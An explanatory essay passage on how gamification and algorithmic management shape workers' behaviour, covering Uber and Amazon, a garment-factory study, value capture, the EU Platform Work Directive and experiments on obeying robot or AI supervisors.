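The trouble comes earlier. Suppose the driver is willing to do the first eight trips for 8 each, but after that is tired and wants at least 14. Without the bonus, they would stop after eight. With it, the remaining twelve average 15, so they carry on. If they finish, they have earned 260 for work they would have done for 232, which leaves them 28 ahead, compared with 16 if they had stopped after eight. But if demand dries up after the seventeenth trip, they have earned 170 for work they wanted at least 190 for,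 and are 20 behind. The driver bears the whole risk of falling short, while the platform gets nine extra trips at the ordinary rate. (The platform also decides who gets the next trip, which gives it some control over how that risk turns out.)

An earnings-goal alert is different. If a driver has made 320 today and gets a message that they are 10 short of 330, the next trip still pays 10, as it would have without the message. The alert is true and takes nothing from the driver. It works by making an arbitrary number feel like a finishing line just as the driver has decided to go home.

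### Uber's drivers

Both devices come from real life. In 2017 the *New York Times* reporter Noam Scheiber described how Uber used psychology and games to influence when, where and how long its drivers worked. When drivers tried to log off, the app showed them how close they were to an earnings goal, and one of these goals was indeed $330. The app also lined up the next passenger before the current trip ended. Some drivers complained that this left them no time to use the toilet, and Uber added a pause button. Most drivers were men, and some male managers texted them under a woman's name because more drivers then did what the texts suggested.

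Uber replied that any driver could stop work by tapping a button. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about queued trips, at least once the pause button existed, and drivers lost no income by having another passenger ready. But it does not address the messages from invented women, which worked by deceiving drivers about who was writing to them. The investigation shows what the company tried and why, but does not independently measure how many extra hours drivers worked as a result.

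For *"Making Out" While Driving*, Cameron (2022) drove for a ride-hailing company, took 112 rides as a passenger, and interviewed 63 drivers in 23 North American cities, many of them two or three times over several years. Almost all of them drove to pay for household essentials. They had no workmates to compete with, and most did not know any other drivers, but they had still made two games out of the job.

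Drivers playing what Cameron calls the relational game try to give passengers a good time and measure their success by their ratings. One kept three phone chargers, two blankets, water and an umbrella in the car. Another filled his with fairy lights and glow sticks at weekends. These drivers did not report earning more in tips. All the drivers she interviewed could give their rating to two decimal places. Many were determined to keep it almost perfect, though the company required only a rating in the mid-4s and going from 4.8 to 4.9 brought no concrete benefit. One driver admitted to checking the app more than he drove.

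In the efficiency game, drivers try to make the most money in the least time. They discourage conversation, refuse to stop at McDonald's, and keep their own accounts in spreadsheets or ledgers because the app leaves out fuel, waiting time and wear on the car. Many ignore the app's alerts about high demand, and some drive away from the areas it flags.

The difference matters because the relational players also tended to trust the software about everything else. They called the algorithm "fair" or "fantastic" and followed its suggestions about when and where to drive. One accepted 98 or 99% of the trips it offered, and one credited "God and the algorithm" for his earnings without knowing how the algorithm worked. The ratings were real evidence that passengers liked them, and they seem to have taken this as evidence that the whole system worked in their favor. The efficiency players, who had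 checked their pay, were much more suspicious.

Interviews can't establish whether the relational game led people to trust the company or whether people who already trusted it were drawn to that game. Cameron also didn't set out to measure whether either game lengthened drivers' hours. Her field notes contain one small piece of evidence that incentives can. In January 2018 she wrote that she really wanted to rest but that the company had been sending her incentives all week, and she ended the note, "Fine, I'll drive."

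Leaving out the driver's expenses is more serious than adding fairy lights. Tech Policy Press' *The Game Behind the Gig Economy* cites a 2025 Human Rights Watch report in which gig workers averaged $5.12 an hour after expenses. If each trip in the bonus example costs the driver 3 in fuel and wear, the full block of 20 brings in 200, or 10 a trip, but the app still shows 260, or 13 a trip. Even if every figure in the app is correct, a driver who works late for the larger number is acting on a false belief about what the work pays.

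### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon began testing games in its warehouses in 2017. Two years later, Greg Bensinger of the *Washington Post* reported that they appeared on small screens at the workstations of "pickers" and "stowers", who spend ten or more hours a day taking goods off shelves or putting them on. In games like MissionRacer and CastleCrafter, something on the screen moved as the worker moved real items, such as a car going around a track. Martineau and Di Stefano, in *Amazon Expands Effort to 'Gamify' Warehouse Work*, found that the programme had since spread to at least 20 states and that workers could earn virtual pets.

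Prizes like these cost almost nothing. The game had no pay attached, but workers in at least one warehouse tried to turn it back into a piece rate by using high scores to press managers for "Swag Bucks", which they could spend on Amazon-branded clothes and stickers.

Amazon said that the games were optional and that employees could play anonymously or switch between games. According to SCDigest (2021), a trade publication, employees liked the relief from tedium, but some suspected that the games were a new way to monitor them and make them work faster. These accounts don't show how much the games changed the pace of work. The best evidence of how games affect pace comes from a clothing factory.

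### A number on a screen

In *A Numbers Game*, Ranganathan and Benson (2020) studied an Indian factory that made trousers and jackets. In late 2012, the factory installed electronic readers at the workstations on three of its twelve production lines. Workers scanned a tag on each garment before working on it, and a small screen showed their output and their "current efficiency", which compared the time allowed for a task with the time taken.

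The number had no consequences for the workers. The factory paid fixed salaries, supervisors didn't look at the figures, and nobody had ever downloaded the individual data before the researchers asked for it. The workers knew this. The factory had also picked the lines because they were closest to the offices of the engineers who maintained the equipment, which was unrelated to output, so the rollout was close to an experiment on the effect of a number by itself.

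| Average efficiency of the line | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trousers, with screens | 64.2% | 73.0% |
| Trousers, no screens | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| Jackets, with screens | 68.8% | 63.9% |
| Jackets, no screens | 57.5% | 62.1% |

Compared with lines that had no screens, efficiency rose by 8.1 percentage points on trousers (about 12.5% in relative terms) and fell by 9.4 points on jackets. The average effect across all lines was close to zero, so a manager who looked only at the total would have missed both changes.

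The researchers spent a year in the factory to find out why. Workers on the trouser lines had boring jobs, and the number of pieces was a fair measure of their work. They said they slipped into a game without realising it. Most chose 100% as the winning score, perhaps because Indian schools mark exams out of 100. The engineers expected only 80%, and the factory average was around 60%. One woman tried to beat her previous day's score by a point each day. Ranganathan and Benson call this auto-gamification. They trace it to the screens, which gave workers a clear personal goal, a way to compete with themselves, and private feedback in real time.

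Jackets take about three times as long to make, and the people who made them saw the work as a craft. A jacket with a wrinkle in the seam is a bad jacket however quickly it was finished. These workers also found themselves playing for a better number, but the number didn't measure the workmanship they were proud of, and they said it reduced them to a figure.

Only one jacket line had screens, so the fall might reflect something peculiar to that line. But the trouser workers showed a similar pattern. Their efficiency rose by 5.0 points on quick tasks such as sewing in a care label, which should take 11 seconds, and fell by 4.2 points on slower ones such as attaching a waistband, although the drop is only borderline statistically significant. The effects were also more than a novelty, since the output data continue for two years after the screens arrived and the researchers started their fieldwork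 about a year and a half after installation.

Ramirez (2017), in *Three Essays on Non-Monetary Incentives and Employee Compensation*, similarly found that online workers on Mechanical Turk who received a badge for reaching a performance target were about 9.4% more productive than a control group, even though the badge was private and had no monetary value.

These results make it likely that a conversational assistant could accidentally start the same kind of game. If it asks a user each evening how many words of their novel they have written, and compares the answer with yesterday's, it supplies all three features that drew in the trouser workers. But writing a novel is more like making a jacket, so the user will probably either come to dislike writing or keep at it and start to care about the wrong thing.

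### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls caring about the wrong thing in this way value capture. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple who, on a long holiday in Europe with friends, turned down operas and dinners because they hadn't reached the daily step goal on their Fitbits. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than friendship. The step count was simply clearer than the value of an opera or a dinner with friends.

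His definition has three parts, and the would-be novelist can illustrate each of them:

1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. The user wants to write a good novel, and has only a vague idea of what would make it good.
2. Their surroundings present them with a simplified version of one of those values, often a number. The assistant reports 800 words today and a streak of 19 days.
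3. The simplified version, just as it stands, comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life. The user now judges each evening by its word count, and puts off cutting a weak chapter because the total would go down.

Value capture requires a change in what a person values, not just a response to a reward. Nguyen's main example is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News & World Report*. Before it existed, applicants read about schools, visited them and had to ask themselves what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most of them tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them. Many deans also chased the rankings, but their own values may not have changed, since donations and applications fell if their school slipped. A driver who takes three more trips for a bonus of 60 is like the deans, while one who buys sausages and water to raise a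 rating from 4.8 to 4.9, with nothing to gain from it, may be closer to the applicants.

Using a number as a guide is not value capture either. Someone who wants to feel fitter can aim for a step count, check after a few months whether they do feel fitter, and drop the target if they don't. One of Cameron's drivers spent two months raising his rating just for fun, which was not value capture if he could stop afterwards.

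The hardest kind to notice is what Nguyen calls application capture. People still describe their values in the same words, but use the number to judge whether they have lived up to them. A driver might sincerely say that the job is about looking after passengers, and check the rating to see how that is going. Getting a high rating and looking after passengers conflict only in awkward cases, such as when a late passenger wants the driver to speed. Speeding may well earn five stars, but a driver who wants to look after the passenger has a good reason to refuse.

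Nguyen grants that people often agree to all this. They buy a Fitbit because they know it will make them walk more, and it does. But he objects to the kind of value they take on. An institution needs measures that are easy to collect and mean the same thing everywhere, so its measures leave out whatever is particular to one person's life. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) reports on his new book about the problem, *The Score*.

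An assistant that knows its user well might avoid part of this objection by tailoring the measure to them. For example, it could judge a chapter by whether it does what the writer hoped rather than by its word count. But a tailored score would also be more persuasive, and the user would still be letting something else decide what counts as success. Nguyen calls it capture only when people adopt an outside value without adapting it, so whether a tailored score leads to capture depends largely on whether the user or the assistant does the adapting.

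### Do the players mind?

Many workers like these games, and it would be patronising to ignore their view. People invented games at work long before there was software for it. The sociologist Donald Roy reported in 1959 that factory workers stole one another's bananas to fend off what he called "the beast of monotony". Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that she began her research believing gig work was terrible and exploitative, but that many drivers "really liked it". One of the Indian trouser workers, who had done the same operation since starting the job and didn't much care for it, enjoyed the scanner.

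Burawoy could accept all of this, since his argument depends on workers enjoying the game. If nobody liked it, it would produce no consent. The workers' enjoyment is a real benefit, but it can't show that the quota was fair or that the hours were worth it.

People can also get caught up in a game they don't enjoy. A worker on the jacket line told Ranganathan and Benson, "It is hard not to get sucked into the RFID countdown game" (RFID is the technology in the tags), and added that she didn't find it fun. So we can't assume that someone who keeps playing is glad to.

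How people feel about a game depends heavily on whether they accept it. *Mandatory Fun* (Mollick and Rothbard, 2013) reports an 18-day experiment at a fast-growing technology company whose young sales staff sold discount deals for local businesses. For one group, professional designers built a basketball game in which closing a deal with a customer who had already shown interest was a "layup" and closing one from a cold call was a "jump shot". Big screens displayed the score, and the winning team got champagne. A second group had only a leaderboard, and a third had neither.

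The researchers asked how far each player had consented to the game, meaning embraced it. Players who embraced it felt better about work than the control group, and those who did not felt worse. Neither group sold more. strategy+business' *Forced Fun Is No Fun at All* puts the number of employees in the study at 242 and reports that sales slumped among those who resisted the game, while Knowledge at Wharton calls the decline slight. Winning hardly affected how people felt about the game. Since the researchers could not assign consent at random, some of the difference in how players felt about work may reflect people who were already happy there and so more willing to join in. strategy+business' *Are we having fun at work yet* describes similar findings from interviews at two European telemarketing firms, where many employees were annoyed or anxious about mandatory sales contests.

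Imposing a game is a poor way to get more work out of people. The sales game didn't raise anyone's output, and it worsened the mood of those who didn't want it. Even a selfish employer therefore has reason to make games optional, as Amazon says it did.

In a less reassuring follow-up experiment, about 150 students had to play a game but first chose whether its theme would be orcs and wizards or farming. The rules and goals were identical. Some students got the theme they had picked, while those who got the other one paid less attention and disengaged. Having a say in the theme made people more willing to embrace a game they could not refuse, although it gave them no control over anything that affected the result. A platform or an assistant could offer that sort of choice endlessly while retaining control of the target, the scoring and the length of the working day.

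Consent counts for more when it covers what the worker gives up. A driver may love an app's badges and still say, if asked on Monday, that they would rather have gone home at nine on Saturday. The app could ask drivers at the start of a shift when they want to stop, then remind them of that time instead of telling them they are close to an earnings target.

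## How software that assigns work controls the people who do it

Software that assigns work has power over people even without games or bonuses, because it determines who gets the next job. In 1962 the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. People depend more on a source of work when they badly need what it provides, and less when they can easily get the same thing elsewhere. Someone who relies on a single app to pay the rent is therefore less able to ignore its suggestions than a student who delivers food on Fridays and has two other apps to choose from.

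People can also depend on an employer for the work itself. The zookeepers who put up with bad conditions needed the zoo for the animals as well as the salary. A system that assigns both worthwhile and pointless tasks could exploit this dependence by keeping the worthwhile ones for people who never refuse. It is unknown how well this would work, because research on algorithmic management has mostly dealt with workers who need the money.

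### Six ways to control a worker

The management researchers Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin reviewed what was known about this kind of control in *Algorithms at Work* (2020). They started from an older theory that employers control workers by directing, evaluating and disciplining them. Algorithms, they argued, do each of these in two ways:

- Restricting (directing): showing workers only some information and allowing them only some actions.
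- Recommending (directing): making suggestions that steer workers towards the choice the company prefers.
- Recording (evaluating): collecting detailed data on what workers do, often in real time.
- Rating (evaluating): turning customers' scores and other data into a measure of performance.
- Replacing (disciplining): removing workers who fall short, quickly or automatically, and giving their work to others.
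- Rewarding (disciplining): giving workers who do well better pay, better jobs or more choice of hours.

Human managers do all six as well. Kellogg and colleagues think the difference is that algorithms cover more of what workers do, respond instantly, and are harder to understand.

Marta, an invented courier, encounters all six in one evening. She logs on at five, and the app offers her an order. It shows the restaurant, the pay and a 30-second countdown, but hides the customer's address until she accepts (restricting). After the delivery, the app shades the area around the station red on its map and suggests she go there (recommending). She doesn't know that forty other couriers have received the same suggestion, and by the time she arrives there is nothing to deliver.

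Meanwhile the app logs her location, her speed and how long she takes to answer each offer (recording). At eight, a customer gives her two stars because the food is cold. The platform's data show that the restaurant handed it over 15 minutes late, but the stars still lower her score (rating). If her score falls below a threshold that nobody has told her, the platform will automatically suspend her account and another courier will get her orders within seconds (replacing).

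The reward is early access to next week's shifts. Couriers who have accepted at least 85% of their offers can book on Monday at noon, and everyone else has to wait until five, by which time the evening shifts have gone. Marta has accepted 51 of her last 60 offers, exactly 85%, when she gets another order at nine.

| About the nine o'clock order | In the platform's data | On Marta's screen |
|---|---|---|
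| Pay | 4 | 4 |
| Destination | A suburb at the edge of town | Hidden until she accepts |
| Expected time | 40 minutes | Hidden until she accepts |
| Couriers who have already refused it | 3 | Not shown |
| Her acceptance rate if she refuses | 83.6% | Shown afterwards |

Marta usually earns 12 an hour, or 8 in 40 minutes, so she would be 4 better off refusing this order and waiting for ordinary ones. But refusing would push her acceptance rate below 85%. If she then has to work ten hours next week in the afternoon at 9 an hour instead of in the evening at 14, she loses 50, which leaves her 46 worse off overall.

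She could get back above 85% by accepting the next six offers, whatever they pay. If a platform requires an acceptance rate of *a*, each refusal takes *a* / (1 − *a*) acceptances to offset, which is 5.7 at 85% and 19 at 95%. So a platform can truthfully say that its couriers are free to turn down any order, and still make it very hard for them to turn down more than a few.

Real refusals can also hurt workers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) draws on Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries. Drivers there said they had accepted rides they thought were unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers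 of wrongdoing. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer the survey, so these figures may not hold for platform workers in general. Still, a worker who hears of a few colleagues losing their accounts for no good reason will probably refuse less often.

The software sometimes also penalises people for not working, whatever the reason. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised riders. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the system cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were sick or on strike.

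### What Uber's drivers could not see

An information asymmetry exists when one side of a deal has relevant information that the other side lacks. Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark made the term central to the study of platform work with *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016). They spent nine months studying Uber's American drivers, mainly by reading their online forums, and also interviewed a few.

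Uber described its drivers as independent entrepreneurs who used its software to find customers. Rosenblat and Stark found that drivers lacked the information an entrepreneur would want. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride, without seeing where the passenger was going or whether the trip would pay, and those who refused or cancelled too often risked losing access to the app. Uber also showed them maps of areas where high demand had pushed up fares. Some drivers headed to these areas only to find that the higher fares had disappeared before they arrived, and experienced drivers advised newcomers not to chase them.

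Forums attract people with complaints, and this study describes the app as it was a decade ago. Uber has since begun to show many American drivers the destination and fare before they accept. There is also a good reason to hide the destination, since drivers who can see it may refuse to take people to poor neighbourhoods. But drivers bore the cost of hiding it, because they had to accept unprofitable trips without knowing which ones they were.

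The same asymmetry affects what workers believe about the purpose of their work. If an app shows Marta a message that the bag holds somebody's medicine, she can't open the bag to check. If the message is that a neighbourhood is short of couriers tonight and people are waiting for their dinner, she can't check that either, because only the platform has the figures. A worker who depends on the system for both the job and the facts about it can't independently verify whether the work matters as much as the system indicates.

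### An AI system in the manager's place

Algorithmic control also affects salaried employees who have a human boss. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 workers: six doctors, five bank employees and five people in scheduling, recruiting and similar work. All had used their system for at least three months, and they demonstrated it during the interviews. Each interview took place at work and lasted about an hour and a half.

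The researchers found that AI systems had three roles, including assistant and arbiter. For the doctors, the AI was an assistant that might flag a possible bleed on a scan, but the doctor decided. For the bank employees, it was an arbiter that approved or rejected loans, and they had to explain its decisions to customers without knowing the reasons. When the system approved one client and rejected his friend, who was in a very similar situation, their loan officer could only apologise.

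The AI acted as a manager for the remaining five: two crew members at chain businesses, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst. They needed to explain a decision only when they departed from the system. The recruiting director said his team usually accepted the AI's recommendation, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Nobody had ordered the team to obey. But if agreeing is effortless and disagreeing means justifying yourself to colleagues, most people will agree most of the time, including in some cases where they would have decided otherwise on their own.

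The crew members had less room to disagree, because someone came in to check whether staff were following the system. One described a cycle in which the inspector nagged, the staff complied for a while, and then they went back to their own way of working. The supply chain analyst saw the same behaviour from above and had little patience with it, since one person who ignores the system's output can disrupt everyone else's work. He has a point, because much of the work the software assigns depends on other people doing their part, and a worker who sees only their own tasks can't tell which instructions matter.

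The same crew member had noticed that one colleague was always at the bar. He suspected that the system gave stations to whoever was fastest, but could not find out. Lee and colleagues conclude that workers like him need to be able to challenge patterns of assignments, not just single ones. Any one shift at the bar is easy to justify, and only a record of many shifts would show whether the system keeps giving the good stations to the same people.

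He also said he missed "the connections I had with managers or even other workers", because he interacted with them so much less. Under the system, workers had fewer occasions to ask a supervisor for an exception or learn from a colleague how things were done. This could make them more dependent on the system over time, since people find out by talking to colleagues that an instruction is unusual or that everyone else ignores it.

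All this evidence comes from five people, and this crew member is the only worker Lee and colleagues quote on the loss of contact. The interviews are good evidence that these things happen and how, but they can't show how often. They also had no comparison group with a human manager, and workers usually have to explain why they disagree with a human manager's recommendation too.

### Autonomy, workload and health

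Larger surveys mostly find that workers under algorithmic management are worse off. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a recent Eurofound study that links algorithmic performance monitoring to more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, lists similar findings from the worker surveys in an OECD report: lower job satisfaction and trust, and more work, stress and insecurity.

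These are correlations, and companies may install monitoring software where the work is already hectic, so some of the strain may have been there before the software. In the OECD's survey of managers, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, many thought the tools improved their decisions and made their own jobs more satisfying, but they were not the people receiving the instructions. Their most common concern was that nobody was clearly accountable when the software made a wrong decision. The next most common was that they could not follow its logic, which means they may be unable to explain a decision to a worker who asks.

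How much autonomy people lose depends on what the software is for. A review in World Commerce Review found that the effects on job quality tend to be worse when a system prescribes what to do than when it supports people in doing it. AI can also increase autonomy. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that software developers who adopted AI tools, which were closer to assistants than managers, spent less time on coordination and project management and more on programming, which made their work more autonomous.

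Autonomy over hours and methods does not always protect people from overwork. In *Good Gig, Bad Gig* (2019), Alex Wood, Mark Graham and colleagues studied people in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa who did online freelance work, such as writing and data entry, for clients abroad. They found that the work offered plenty of autonomy and variety but was also isolating and exhausting, with unsocial hours. Clients chose freelancers largely by their ratings, and there were far more freelancers than jobs, so people worked through the night to keep a client happy even though the platforms did not tell them how to work.

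### What workers get out of it

Many people take platform work because they can stop and start when they like, and for some of them this is worth a lot of money. In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), Keith Chen, Judith Chevalier and colleagues used Uber's data to estimate how much drivers gained from choosing their hours. They inferred each driver's reservation wage from the hours in which they did and didn't drive. It varied a great deal from one hour to the next, as one would expect of people with children to collect or other jobs to go to. They estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much from the work as they would have under a less flexible arrangement. (One of the researchers worked for Uber.)

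This is a strong argument against assuming that platform workers would be better off with ordinary shifts. It does not settle whether they are free once they log on, since a driver can value choosing when to start and still dislike having 15 seconds to decide whether to accept a trip. Flexibility is also worth less on an app like Marta's, which gives the good hours to people who rarely refuse work.

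Workers may also find software fairer than a supervisor who gives the easy jobs to friends. In a field experiment at an Alibaba warehouse in China, Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and colleagues had some workers get their lists of items to collect from a machine and others from a person. Those who got them from the machine considered the process fairer, and also worked faster. But people can only judge the fairness they see. The crew member with the colleague who was always at the bar had no human favouritism to complain about and suspected the system anyway. (How people respond when an AI openly acts as their boss is a separate question.)

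### Outwitting the system

Workers learn how the software behaves and use that to their advantage. In 2019, the television station WJLA filmed Uber and Lyft drivers at an airport near Washington all switching off their apps for a minute or two before a flight landed. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised the fare, and the drivers switched their apps back on. The next year, Bloomberg reported that people were hanging phones in trees outside a Whole Foods near Chicago. Amazon's delivery software seemed to favour the nearest driver, and the trees were closer to the store than any car.

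The airport trick benefited all the drivers there at the expense of passengers and the platforms, whereas the phones in the trees diverted orders away from drivers who were waiting honestly in the car park.

In the United States, some DoorDash couriers agreed online to decline every order below about $7, under the slogan #DeclineNow. When one courier refuses a low-paying order, the platform offers it to another and the refuser's acceptance rate drops, but if nearly all couriers refuse, the platform has to raise the pay or leave the order undelivered. The plan fails if too many couriers accept these orders because they can't afford to wait. Couriers also have to create their own way to talk to each other, because they share no workplace.

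Kellogg and colleagues call many such tactics "algoactivism". The tactics show that control through software is never complete, but they do little to protect any one worker. A company can change its software overnight, and the people who depend most on the work have the most to lose if the company catches them.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's main legal response is the Platform Work Directive. According to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), the EU adopted it in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the directive's rules on algorithmic transparency as the EU's first.

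The directive presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. This matters because employees have rights such as a minimum wage and sick pay, and the Commission estimates that platforms misclassify about one in five of their workers as self-employed. Its rules on algorithms mostly protect self-employed people too:

- Information: a platform must tell people in writing which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what data these use, and which factors count most.
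- Human decisions: only a human being may suspend someone or close their account.
- Review: people can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and have a human review it. The platform must reply within two weeks, and must correct the decision or pay compensation if it violated the person's rights.
- Forbidden data: a platform may not process data on people's emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, or try to predict whether they will join a union.
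- Pressure: a platform may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on its employees or endanger their health.
- Consultation: a platform must consult workers' representatives before it makes major changes to these systems, and give workers a private channel to contact one another.

Under these rules, Marta could find out that accepting 85% of her offers gets her the evening shifts. She could ask a human to review a decision based on the two-star rating, and point to the restaurant's delay. An algorithm could not close her account. But the directive does not expressly stop the platform from rewarding high acceptance rates, so refusing the nine o'clock order might still cost her 50. Her best argument would be that the platform's rule puts undue pressure on her, but she would have to count as an employee to make it.

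A right to have single decisions reviewed also does little for someone like the crew member who wanted to know why the same person was always at the bar. The directive gives platform workers more help with such patterns, because it requires platforms to evaluate their systems' effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. It would not help the crew member even if he worked in the EU, because he works for an ordinary employer rather than a platform.

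The directive's ban on using emotional data is its most relevant rule for meaningful work. A platform that could tell when a courier was lonely or discouraged could choose that moment to send a message about how much people need them. The directive forbids this kind of targeting, but only for paid work done through a platform. It doesn't cover a companion chatbot that suggests a project to a lonely user, so other laws, such as the EU's ban on manipulative AI, would have to address that case.

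### Four countries out of 27

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had written the directive into national law by the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian summary of a count by EUobserver. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three, leaving out Lithuania. About ten other countries had finished consulting unions and employers or had published a plan. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

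The delay matters because a directive, unlike an EU regulation, generally gives people no rights against a private company until their country turns it into national law. Couriers in most of the EU therefore can't yet use this one to demand an explanation from a platform. The Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive on whistle-blowers. Passing a law may not be enough either, as unions expect some countries to use the occasion to weaken their existing labour laws, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026).

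Platform workers in these countries still have some protection from older laws. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, as Simet and Bacciarelli note. But such cases can take years, and a driver who loses an account needs the income that week.

### The planned Quality Jobs Act

For people with ordinary jobs, the Commission plans a Quality Jobs Act, which its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced in 2025. The European Commission (2026) gathered views from 12 trade unions and 22 employers' organisations that winter and opened a second round in July 2026, when it promised a proposal "later this year". Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped to have the proposal adopted in early December. As of 5 December, the Commission does not appear to have published it.

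*The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) lists five areas the act may cover: algorithmic management and AI at work, health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. In August it was unclear whether all five would get new rules, or whether the rules would come as one law or several. Parliament has already called for legislation on algorithmic management (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

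Aloisi and De Stefano think existing law is not enough. The Platform Work Directive covers only platforms. The EU's AI Act treats some AI systems for employment as high-risk, but a simple rule-based scheduling program may not count as AI. Data protection law covers every employer, but a company can handle its workers' data properly and still set them unreasonable targets. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess the risks to health and autonomy before they install a system, and to remain responsible for software they buy from others. They also want unions to be able to bargain over whether and how a company introduces a system, because workers have no real influence if they hear about it only shortly before it arrives.

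Any such law is probably years away. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and its deadline came five years later. Most countries have missed it.

### Consulting workers in three German firms

Employers may object that giving workers a say in the software will lower productivity. Milanez tested this for the OECD in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, using a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, and the researchers varied its design in ways that would affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works council, which German employees elect to represent them, then discussed which design they wanted.

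*Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management* reports that the participants agreed on a design that they judged would preserve the productivity gains and improve the jobs. Aloisi and De Stefano go further and write that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality", but the participants were only judging a simulated system. Nobody has yet shown that the design would do both over a year on a real production line. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more people, in more sectors and in other countries.

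The choice of Germany matters because, as *Between control and participation* (2024), a case study of another German company, points out, German law makes it relatively easy for workers to be heard. A German employer generally needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors staff. This gives managers a good reason to look for a design that both sides like, and managers elsewhere may not do so.

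Other evidence suggests that consultation works only when workers have some power. TUAC reports that the harms of algorithmic management are milder in the Nordic countries where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. It also reports that 63% of the firms in the OECD's survey claimed to consult workers about these tools but mainly consulted managers. Couriers who have never met one another have even less power, and few of them have anything like a works council.

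## Whether people accept an AI as their boss

Couriers follow an app's instructions mainly because they need the income, so their obedience is weak evidence that people would accept an AI as an authority. Experiments that openly put a robot or an AI in charge have had mixed results. People usually obey it less often than they obey a human, and they expect less respect for a job with an AI manager. But many still obey it, some after saying they want to stop. In one experiment, people accepted much lower pay from an AI manager without finding it any less fair.

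### Renaming files for a robot

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, gave people at the University of Manitoba the extremely dull job of changing file extensions from .jpg to .png by hand for up to 80 minutes. The researchers falsely said they needed the data for machine learning. They told each person three times, twice aloud and once in writing, that they could leave whenever they liked.

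Half of the participants worked under a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and the other half under a 58 cm robot with a childlike voice, which someone in the next room secretly operated. When a participant tried to stop, the actor or the robot replied, "Please continue. We need more data." If the participant insisted, the replies became firmer, ending with a statement that the experiment required them to go on. The researchers' own account, *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), reports that 86% of people stayed to the end with the actor and 46% with the robot.

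People argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some said afterwards that it might have been broken, but they had carried on anyway. Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that 76% considered it a legitimate authority, though they found it hard to explain why. The research project was fictitious, but one participant seems to have felt guilty about letting it down. When the robot announced that it was notifying the lead researcher that the experiment was over, the participant apologised and said, "I didn't want to stop the research."

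It is unclear how much of the authority belonged to the robot. The participants had come to a university to help with research, so they may have been obeying the scientists who put the robot there. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers' suggestion that people may transfer the authority from the robot to a person. *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reports further experiments with different kinds of robot. Again, about half of the participants continued after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no sign that the robot's body or apparent independence made a difference, and suggested that its perceived status as an authority might matter more. If they are right, an employer could give a system much of its authority by announcing that it is in charge.

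A Polish team repeated the experiment with Pepper, another humanoid robot. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, found a much smaller difference in obedience: 63% under the robot and 75% under a human. But people did less work under the robot, and many of those who stayed seem to have stopped trying. According to SWPS University, where the experiment took place, participants renamed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the human. They took an average of 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human. This gap is bigger than the one in the number of files, perhaps because a few very slow people raised the average.

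The Manitoba experiment is less dated than it may seem, because a human operator supplied the robot's side of the conversation. This let the robot respond to arguments in a way that little software could in 2013. People's expectations of machines have since changed, which might explain why the gap between robot and human was smaller in 2025, but the two experiments also differed in country, robot and procedure.

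### When the instruction is unethical

*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) reports four experiments, with 1,701 participants in total, in which people were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This seems to be partly because they thought of the AI as having less of a mind. The difference also depended on people's age and how readily they comply with instructions in general.

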